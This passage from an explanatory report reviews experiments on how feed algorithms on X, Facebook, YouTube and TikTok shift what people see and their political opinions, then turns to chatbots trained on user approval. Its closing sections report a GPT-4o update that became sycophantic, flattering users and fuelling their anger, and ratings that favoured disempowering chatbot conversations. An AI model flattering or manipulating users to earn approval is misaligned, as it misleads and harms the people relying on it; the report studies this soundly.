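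This test identifies planned influence, which isn't always harmful. The jazz strategy fails because the system plays the first three songs only to create a taste for jazz, but the listener may have asked for that. The one-step recommender in the 2022 simulation passes because it never planned ahead, even though it moved people in the same direction as the system that did.

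## The experiment that switched X's feed algorithm on and off

The simulations in the previous section assumed that recommendations change people, and Gauthier and colleagues tested whether a real feed does. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to keep to either the For You feed or the chronological Following feed for seven weeks, then asked about their politics. People who started using the algorithm ended up slightly more conservative on current issues than those who didn't, but people who stopped using it did not move the other way.

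### Two experiments in one

YouGov, a polling company, recruited people from its panel who used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last one. The researchers didn't need X's cooperation, because any user could choose between the two feeds. They registered their plan in advance, assigned each participant to a feed at random, and paid them $2.50 for staying on it.

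Before the experiment, 3,759 participants (76%) had used the For You feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 (24%) had used the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments. Among the For You users, the researchers compared those who switched the algorithm off with those who left it on. Among the chronological users, they compared those who switched it on with those who left it off.

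The table shows the answers at the end of the seven weeks. It groups people by the feed they were told to use, whether or not they did. This keeps the groups comparable but makes any effect look slightly smaller.

| | Left algorithm off | Switched it on | Left algorithm on | Switched it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Share of policy priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
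| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the share of Republican priorities, which included inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. The measure appears to cover each person's top three issues. If so, the rise is equivalent to one person in seven replacing one of their other issues with a Republican priority.

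Gauthier and colleagues measured answers in standard deviations (SD) so they could combine questions with different scales. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved an index of all the policy and news questions 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If the answers followed a bell curve, a random person who had switched it on would be more conservative than a random person who hadn't about 53% of the time, so the political effect is small.

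Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02 SD, and not in a liberal direction. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.05 SD either way, so an effect as large as the one from switching on would almost certainly have been detected. Engagement fell by 0.06 SD, which could be chance. If the researchers had compared everyone on one feed with everyone on the other, regardless of their original feed, they would have found a political effect of roughly 0.02 SD and probably reported that the algorithm had no effect.

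Switching the algorithm on or off didn't affect a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. The estimates were −0.004 SD for switching it on and 0.002 SD for switching it off. Milli and colleagues had found that people thought worse of the other side straight after reading posts chosen by the algorithm, but in this experiment seven weeks of such posts didn't detectably change that feeling. Wellbeing didn't change detectably either.

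Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinions, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

### What the algorithm changed in the feed

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The researchers used Llama 3, a language model, to label the posts and the accounts that posted them.

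| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm favoured conservative posts, but participants, 46% of whom were Democrats and 21% Republicans, still saw nearly twice as many liberal ones. The fall in posts from news outlets was much larger. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the communication researcher Judith Möller found that fall especially worrying because people on the algorithmic feed saw less material that journalists had checked. Participants got all these changes at once, so the experiment can't show whether the extra conservative posts, the missing news or something else changed their opinions.

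The algorithm may have shifted users' political attitudes without being designed to. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests the shift may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, since the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. But the experiment measured only the algorithm's effects, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that these may depend on the owner's preferences.

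### How a follow list preserves the algorithm's choices

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. The proposed explanation is that the For You feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, including those of political activists, and users follow some of the accounts whose posts they like. If they later return to the chronological feed, they stop seeing posts from accounts they don't follow, but still see posts from the activists they followed.

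The follow lists of 2,387 participants fit this explanation. People who had switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow any conservative account, and the share of conservative activists among the accounts they followed was 0.18 standard deviations higher. They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

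The researchers also looked at what the chronological feed would have shown each person at the end of the experiment. For people who had switched the algorithm on, about 24 in 100 posts in that feed came from conservative accounts, compared with about 15 in 100 for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. This is a difference of 9.0 percentage points, or 60%.

A few follows can produce such a change. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and 15 of them are conservative. The algorithm shows her posts from three conservative activists who each post four times a day, and she follows them. The conservative share of her chronological feed rises from 15% to 24%, or 27 of 112 posts a day.

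The 9-point figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the whole sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed. The figure also looks high because the share of people who followed any conservative account rose by only 3.7 points. Even if those extra followers saw nothing but conservative posts, they would raise the average by only that much. Either people who already followed conservative accounts added many more, or the small group with the extension was unusual.

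A follow is some evidence of a user's tastes, since she chose the account and can drop it at any time. But she could choose only among accounts she had come across, and the algorithm had picked many of those. A system that treats her follow list as independent evidence of her tastes therefore counts some of the effect of its earlier recommendations as her preference, as MovieLens does when a displayed prediction has influenced a rating.

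Researchers have the same problem when they use the chronological feed as a neutral comparison. If years of recommendations have already shaped people's follow lists, comparing the two feeds, as Milli and colleagues did, will understate what the algorithm has done. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), which compares X's two feeds using automated accounts, acknowledges the related problem that what an account does in one feed may change what X shows it in the other.

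The experiment provides indirect evidence that the algorithm's effects persist after people switch it off. This evidence comes from what the chronological feeds would have contained and from the lack of change among people who switched the algorithm off. Nobody switched it on, switched it off again and then answered the political questions, so a press release, Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), is wrong to say that the effects "are shown to persist even after users return to a chronological feed".

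### Why Meta's experiment found no effect

The best-known earlier experiment tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the normal algorithmic feed to a chronological one during the 2020 American election.

What people saw changed a lot. On both platforms they saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, and they spent much less time there. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers found no significant effect over three months on affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

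Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. Neil Malhotra, one of the study's lead authors, said the role of social media in increasing polarisation is "potentially overstated", but added that it could still have contributed in the past (Savchuk, 2023, *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*). A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and also found no measurable change in attitudes.

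The results from Meta and X agree wherever the experiments tested the same thing. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes on any of the platforms, and neither study found an effect on affective polarisation. Unlike Meta's, the X experiment included people who were not already using the algorithm, and only their opinions changed. Savchuk reports that Malhotra and his colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that increasing people's exposure to some content might do more than reducing it.

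If using the algorithm has a lasting effect, people who have used it for years should already show that effect. The first table is consistent with this. After seven weeks, the results were similar for people who had switched the algorithm on and people who had used it all along (42.5% and 43.3% on Republican priorities, 40.9% and 41.0% on Zelensky). But people had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups could be similar for other reasons.

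In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article for Bocconi University, Costa asks what a few years of using the algorithm might do if seven weeks can shift opinions. The same pattern bears on this question. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, long-standing users of the algorithm should be far more conservative than people who had just switched to it. They weren't, so most of the effect may come early.

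Meta's null result may have other explanations besides follow lists. Malhotra points out that political views are hard to shift and that people who find a feed dull go elsewhere. Participants with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and Reddit, which have their own algorithms. Follow lists may also matter less on Facebook, where many connections are friends and relatives people would have added anyway.

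Experiments in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook offer some support for the explanation based on follow lists, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 that reduced political polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, appeared to reduce support for Trump, though the effect missed the threshold set in advance. Leaving Facebook also changes many other things, such as how people spend their evenings.

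### What neither experiment could measure

A small effect in a short experiment could still matter over many years. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* estimates that changing Facebook's feed for a month and a half shifted affective polarisation by less than 0.03 SD, compared with a nationwide increase of 1.1 SD. If none of the effect faded, 0.03 SD every month and a half would add up to 1.1 SD in less than five years. Some of it surely would fade, and the institute gives other reasons to doubt that social media contributed so much. But it concludes that the Meta experiments were too small to test the claim.

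Both experiments also miss how ranking changes what people post, because the resulting posts reach users of either feed. Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, objects that even an experiment as big as Meta's could not alter the platform's history or its effects on creators. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about Meta's study in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that debates about platforms have neglected the effect on what people post by focusing on individual beliefs. The complaints that publishers and political parties made to Facebook suggest that this effect can be large.

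### How well the X result stands up

Random assignment provides fairly strong evidence for the effect of switching the algorithm on among the people who tried it. The explanation for the asymmetry is less certain, because the experiment did not assign people's original feeds. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older and more often white, and were more likely to have a degree and use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the results held.

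They could not do this for traits they hadn't measured. Users who chose the chronological feed had to override X's default, so they may care more about controlling what they see. They might also react differently to a sudden stream of posts from strangers, perhaps because it was new to them. If so, the algorithm might never have had the same effect on the other 76%, and switching it off would leave no such effect to undo.

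Celia Díaz Catalán, an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the study gives no information about newcomers. A direct test would recruit new X users, assign their first feed at random, and move half of each group to the other feed some months later.

Compliance with the assigned feed is a smaller problem. The researchers could check the setting only for people who ran the browser extension, and 89% of those were on the right feed. In the full sample, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some may have said so because they were being paid. But people using the wrong feed would usually make the measured effects smaller, and the results held among participants whose setting the researchers had checked.

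About a fifth of participants dropped out before the final survey, 22.7% of those who had to switch feeds and 20.9% of the others. The gap narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, so Möller is putting it a bit strongly when he finds it striking that people who had to switch were "significantly more likely" to leave. The researchers calculated how far selective dropout could have distorted the results and concluded that it didn't explain them.

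The same experiment may not give the same result today. X has since rewritten the ranking system, and in July 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, admitted that the algorithm had favoured conflict between strangers, according to Qué!'s *X admite que su algoritmo roto premia el conflicto* (2026). Bier promised that posts would mainly reach people who follow each other. If X has kept that promise, users will discover fewer new activists through the feed, and the process Gauthier and colleagues describe should be weaker.

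The direction of the effect may also vary between countries, because it depends on which posts get the most engagement. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) audited what German users would see if they followed comparable politicians from every party in parliament. X's default feed showed them more from the far-right AfD than from any other party. This suggests the tilt in content isn't confined to the United States, but the audit didn't measure anyone's opinions.

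### Persuasion or a change in preferences

The researchers asked people in randomly assigned groups questions outside the feed, so the experiment can show a change in the person, which a log of clicks cannot. The groups' answers differed, so the feed changed some people's political attitudes, not just X's estimate of them.

Persuasion is one way a preference can change, so persuasion and preference shift aren't alternatives here. The answers about Trump and Zelensky are judgements about people and events, and a change in those is most naturally called persuasion. The activists who wrote the posts did the persuading, while the algorithm determined who would read them. Policy priorities are closer to preferences, since they concern what people want the government to work on. A man who moves crime up his list after weeks of posts about robberies has changed what he wants from politicians, but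 he may value safety as much as before and just believe it is in more danger.

Möller says that media commonly affect which issues people find important, and are less likely to affect political values or party identification. The results fit that pattern. People's preferences on current issues shifted modestly, probably through persuasion and repeated attention to certain topics, and there was no sign of a change in deeper loyalties. Seven weeks may be too short for loyalties to change, but a feed can have some effect on them, since researchers have changed affective polarisation on X by re-ranking hostile posts, in an experiment covered in a later section.

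The new follows are harder to interpret. The researchers didn't ask people what kinds of post they wanted before and after the experiment, so the follow lists don't show whether people developed a new taste for conservative activists or found ones they would have enjoyed years ago.

People also took the final survey while still on their assigned feeds. In *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*, Stieler quotes the researcher Philipp Lorenz-Spreen as saying that studying long-term effects would require much larger field experiments, either with the platforms' cooperation or on independent platforms built for research. Lorenz-Spreen is not very hopeful that the companies will cooperate.

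## Experimental tests of filter bubbles and echo chambers

The X experiment compared whole feeds, so it tested several ideas at once. The popular account of filter bubbles makes four claims: a recommender narrows what it shows people, people watch what it shows them, their views change as a result, and their changed behaviour leads the recommender to narrow its selection further. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

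In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She described what others call a *rabbit hole*, a sequence of recommendations that favours a person's side and grows more extreme. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covered seven early studies of the recommender and extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender. But this kind of research mostly traced which videos led to which others and rarely measured whether anyone's opinions changed.

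### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site that looked and worked like YouTube. They controlled the recommendations and let people choose freely among them, so they could test whether slanted recommendations change what people watch and whether what people watch changes their views.

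The researchers recruited 7,851 Americans for three experiments, one on gun control and two on the minimum wage. A week after a first survey, participants watched an opening video and then picked each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. They could skip ahead after 30 seconds. The balanced version of the site always offered two videos from each side of the issue. The slanted version offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube's recommendations, which the researchers pruned to get these mixes. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

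The slant sounds stronger than it is. Someone who clicks at random on the slanted site has a 75% chance of staying on the opening video's side at the first choice. At the second choice, the chance is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

because one video from the other side reverses the slant. It falls to about 56% and then 53%. The average over four choices is about 62%, compared with 50% on the balanced site, so random clicking alone would produce a difference of 12 percentage points.

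Conservatives on the slanted site chose liberal videos 12 points less often than conservatives on the balanced site, while liberals on the slanted site chose them 6 points more often than liberals on the balanced one. On both sites, people picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than expected by chance. What the site offered therefore mattered at least as much as what people preferred, perhaps partly because viewers often couldn't tell a video's politics from its thumbnail.

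Opinions moved much less. The researchers averaged several policy questions into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted recommendations had a statistically significant effect in only two comparisons, both in the second minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. A shift of 0.05 equals one person in five moving one step on every five-point question. The researchers found no consistent effect on trust in the media or affective polarisation.

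The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have caught a large immediate effect. Moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, but the difference was statistically significant only on the slanted site. A slanted recommender may therefore help the first video's effect last, but a significant result on one site and a non-significant result on the other don't establish that the two sites differed.

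A fourth experiment, with 1,032 people, tested whether a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos changes people's views. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable extra effect on anyone's views. The researchers had to construct these sequences themselves because YouTube's recommendations didn't produce them. In their data, YouTube recommended slightly more moderate videos after extreme ones.

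These recommendations did not depend on a person's viewing history. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a slanted selection, but not how slanted YouTube's own selection for them would be.

### The viewer's choices and the recommender's

A person's YouTube viewing history reflects both what they wanted and what YouTube offered. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the two with automated accounts (bots). They took the histories of 125 real viewers, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right news, who are rare.

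For each viewer, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. Another always clicked the top recommendation in the sidebar beside the current video, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The bots' videos also didn't become more extreme over time.

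Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects individual preferences and that recommendations are, if anything, moderating. The first claim goes a little too far, because the method compares selective and indifferent viewers on the same platform and doesn't show what either would watch without a recommender. Suppose 5 of the 20 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that clicks at random will watch far-right videos 25% of the time, and a person who always picks them will watch them 100% of the time. The method attributes the 75-point difference to preference, but the person may have found those videos only because YouTube put them in the sidebar. The results are still strong evidence against the claim that YouTube pushes passive viewers towards extremes.

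A second test measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos after a viewer stops watching them. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar had almost no far-right recommendations. A few remained on the homepage even after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly when the far-right history was longer. So a viewer who loses interest in far-right videos can fairly quickly stop seeing most of them recommended, at least on a desktop computer in early 2023. The bots watched at high speed, which may have affected YouTube's recommendations.

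### Who reaches extreme channels

Bots can't show how many people are in this position. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2023), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, including the recommendations YouTube showed them. They used lists compiled by researchers and anti-hate organisations to identify two kinds of channel. They describe "alternative" channels as trying to legitimise discredited views by presenting them as marginalised. The category is broad, and Joe Rogan's channel accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent watching these channels. "Extremist" channels include those of white supremacists such as David Duke.

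Over the study period, 15.4% of participants watched something from an alternative channel and 6.1% from an extremist one. Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Participants who had expressed more hostility to women in a 2018 survey tended to watch more of both kinds of channel. About half of the visits came from outside YouTube, for example through links on other social media.

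To count rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues applied four conditions in turn.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

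One visit in 10,000 is very few, but 3% of American adults is several million people. The last two conditions may also exclude some real cases. Someone may have subscribed to a channel because YouTube recommended it years earlier, just as follow lists on X can still reflect what its algorithm showed users earlier. The study also began after YouTube's 2019 changes to reduce recommendations of borderline videos, so it doesn't cover the period before them.

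People who were already watching these channels did see a narrower selection. Alternative videos made up 48% of the recommendations beside other alternative videos, but were very rare beside mainstream news. This is compatible with the bot study, because a sidebar where half the videos are alternative can still be milder overall than the videos a committed viewer picks from it.

### Audits in other elections and on TikTok

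Other audits find some narrowing, though its strength and direction vary. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) used automated accounts that always followed the next recommendation. Only the accounts trained on very right-wing videos received more and more far-right recommendations as they followed more of them. Liu and colleagues note that the overall rise in extremity in that audit was small.

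*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) found that during France's 2022 presidential campaign, the political videos an account had already watched steered its later news recommendations along similar political lines. YouTube's short videos may work differently. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025), accounts that started with videos about Taiwan's election or the South China Sea soon received mostly unrelated entertainment, which narrowed their feeds without creating much of a political filter bubble.

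TikTok is a useful place to test narrowing because its For You feed depends much less on whom a person follows. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 week-long tests with new accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos supporting one party, then watched whatever the feed recommended, more than 280,000 videos in all.

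Both Democratic and Republican accounts received more content favouring their own side than accounts with no political history did. But Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Most of that opposing content attacked Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of recommendations to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of recommendations to Republican accounts.

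So TikTok's feed was closer to a filter bubble for one party's supporters than for the other's. It could also expose people to opponents in a form likely to annoy them, as could X's ranking, which showed people more posts from the other side than a chronological feed did.

The cause is unknown. Likes, comments, views and follower counts didn't explain the imbalance, but TikTok has data on engagement that outsiders can't see. The training videos may also have contributed. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican set leaned towards independent creators, whose audiences may behave differently. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of the recommendations. They also measured week-old accounts, so the results may not apply to people who have used TikTok for years. No real people used the accounts, so the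 study couldn't measure whether the recommendations changed anyone's opinions.

### Fewer like-minded posts for three months

Meta's experiment with like-minded sources tested whether what people see in their real feeds changes their opinions. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* first reports how common echo chambers were among all American adults who used Facebook in mid-2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

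These figures describe who posted the content. A cousin's holiday photographs count as like-minded if Facebook's classifier predicts that the cousin votes the same way as the user. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

For the experiment, Facebook ranked all posts from like-minded sources lower for half of the participants. The share of posts from these sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, and their number fell from 143 a day to 92. If 7% of the 51 lost posts were political, people lost only three or four political posts from their own side each day. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, with their share rising from 25.6% to 35.9%, while the share from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%.

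The estimated effect was within 0.03 standard deviations of zero on seven of the eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as people with more extreme views or less political knowledge, and found none among 272 estimates.

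This is good evidence that a moderate cut in like-minded posts doesn't quickly reduce polarisation. It is weaker evidence about whether such posts polarised people in the first place, because removing posts may not undo the effect of adding them, as the X experiment suggests. The researchers chose to reduce exposure because increasing it might have done harm.

People in the experiment also became more likely to respond to the like-minded posts they still saw. A recommender could wrongly treat this as a growing taste for such posts. Lowering the posts' scores presumably left only the most appealing ones near the top, so the response rate could rise without any change in preferences.

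### Rankings that reward likes and shares

Most studies so far broke the feedback loop to examine one part of it. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, let a loop run among 1,534 people. Each participant saw a ranked list of ten articles about the same event, from outlets ranging from far left to far right. They clicked on one and could say they would like or share it. Their responses changed the ranking for later participants.

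In the neutral version, everyone saw the same ranking and each click added one point. The other version had separate rankings for the left, centre and right, and each click added one point, or 101 if the reader then liked or shared the article.

In an earlier test with 432 people, those with strong views liked or shared about half of what they clicked on, and others 30% to 40%. Suppose ten moderate readers click on a moderate article and ten far-left readers click on a far-left one. If 35% of the moderates and 50% of the far-left readers like or share what they clicked on, the moderate article gets 360 points on average and the far-left one 510. The far-left article then appears higher for the next moderate reader, and people click more on articles near the top. In this test, moving up one place raised the chance of a click by about 9%, which makes the first of ten articles roughly twice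 as likely to be clicked as the last, other things being equal.

In the main experiment, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side under the personalised ranking that rewarded engagement. Their clicks on centrist articles fell by 15% to 20%. Centrist readers' choices didn't change significantly.

D'Ignazi and colleagues use "polarisation" to mean a wider gap between what the left and right click on. They didn't measure attitudes. They changed personalisation and the engagement reward together, so only their simulations separate the two. In those simulations, personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation. The statistical evidence is weaker than one might expect from 1,534 participants, because people in the same sequence influenced each other through the ranking, and each version had only three sequences per topic. Grouping neighbouring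 clicks gave the same pattern of significant results, which partly addresses this problem, but more sequences would have been better.

This experiment exposes an unexpected weakness in the popular story. A feedback loop can push people towards more extreme material without changing their opinions, because the ranking learns from the most active people on each side and shows everyone else on that side what those people liked.

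### How a real effect could stay hidden

The null results on opinion are fairly precise, but they don't exclude every effect that people worry about, most obviously those that might take years of daily viewing to develop. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the imitation of YouTube, though this was much longer than the median of 101 seconds that Liu and colleagues found in comparable experiments.

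How much this matters depends on how quickly persuasion fades. Suppose each week of slanted recommendations moves someone by an amount e on the opinion scale, and a fraction r of any shift survives to the next week. The total approaches

e + er + er² + … = e / (1 − r)

A weekly shift of 0.005 would be too small for these experiments to detect. If 90% of the accumulated shift carries over from each week to the next, the total builds up towards 0.05, but if only half carries over, it never passes 0.01. A survey taken straight after viewing can't show how much of the shift carries over.

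People's existing opinions could also hide an effect. Most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control many times, and Meta ran its experiment in the last weeks of a bitter election campaign. Both significant effects of slanted recommendations were on the minimum wage, where opinion is less divided by party. Effects might be larger on new issues, or among people who haven't spent years with a similar feed.

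An effect on a small minority is even harder to detect. If 2% of people moved by 0.3 and nobody else moved, the average would shift by only 0.006. The number of participants an experiment needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting 0.006 instead of 0.02 takes about 11 times as many. Liu and colleagues already had trouble recruiting enough people. Recruiting the susceptible group directly would require far fewer participants, and a survey of hostile attitudes like the one in the browsing study could help identify them. But deliberately showing such people more extreme videos would be unethical, so researchers would have to test whether showing them fewer helps.

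*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) is an observational study. It compared 52 Americans who became more willing to support illegal or violent political action over a year with 286 whose views stayed about the same. The first group watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance, which could be a cause or a result of their views. Their exposure to anger fell by 31% between the first and last quarters of the year, whereas a rabbit hole would have increased it.

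The same study found a larger difference in what channels made. Channels especially popular with the first group used 39.8% more angry language in their videos than the other group's favourite channels. Changes in production mostly came before changes in viewing, although for anger in the first group, each seemed to influence the other. The feed experiments on Facebook and X and the experiment on an imitation of YouTube kept the supply of content almost fixed, so they couldn't detect an effect on what creators make.

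No single experiment could close all these gaps. The test on new users suggested for X could also measure slow persuasion if it ran for a year or more and included several opinion surveys, some after everyone had returned to the same feed. To measure effects on creators, a company would have to introduce a ranking change in some countries or language communities before others, so that whole groups of creators faced different incentives. Comparing these groups is less precise than comparing individuals.

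*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users and found an effect on polarisation, so field experiments with real feeds can detect changes in attitude.

### How well each step holds up

Recommenders narrow what some people see. The evidence is clearest for people who already watch partisan or extreme channels. There is weak evidence that YouTube has been sending large numbers of ordinary viewers to those channels since 2019. On TikTok, the effect differed by political party. Much of the like-mindedness on Facebook also comes from whom people know and follow.

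The best-supported claim is that people watch what a system puts in front of them. Changing the mix of recommendations on the imitation of YouTube changed what people watched, and changing the order of articles changed what they clicked.

The link between what people view and their opinions is much weaker. A slanted selection shifted opinions by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons found no shift. X's algorithm did change some opinions, which is evidence that a feed can persuade people but not that narrowing it makes them more extreme.

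Researchers have shown that rankings and clicks can reinforce each other, but they have not demonstrated the full feedback loop, in which a recommender changes someone's views, learns from the resulting behaviour and then shifts those views further.

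## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Unlike a feed, which chooses among things people have already made, a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its own replies. But like YouTube and Facebook, the company behind it can't observe whether what it shows people helps them, so it collects reactions such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, hearts and return visits.

These reactions can shape the chatbot through reinforcement learning, which many long-horizon recommenders also use. The model writes several replies to a message, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. The score usually combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The company chooses how much each signal counts, as with a ranking formula.

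### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. A few days later, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the new replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much *sycophancy*. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the replies also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

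The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Other changes involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, but it hasn't published how much each one contributed.

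An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. A man asks whether he should put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and has a 90% chance. If the thumbs-up has weight w, the flattering reply wins when

0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w

which happens when w is above 0.5. The main signal still prefers the frank reply, but it no longer decides the result.

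In OpenAI's tests before the launch, the model did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. No test required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. That response was weak evidence, because OpenAI's user tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. Facebook had made a similar mistake when it judged changes to its points system by their effect on points.

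OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before launches, add an optional trial phase, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which also has to be measured by proxy, as YouTube found.

Thumbs ratings can favour worrying conversations on other chatbots too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and found that conversations flagged as potentially disempowering had a higher share of thumbs-ups than conversations in general. Roughly, these were conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values.

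### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for what happens as approval gets more weight. It uses the heart that people can add to a reply from the company's chatbot, a signal chosen partly because it predicted retention. When the share of replies that a new user hearted was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

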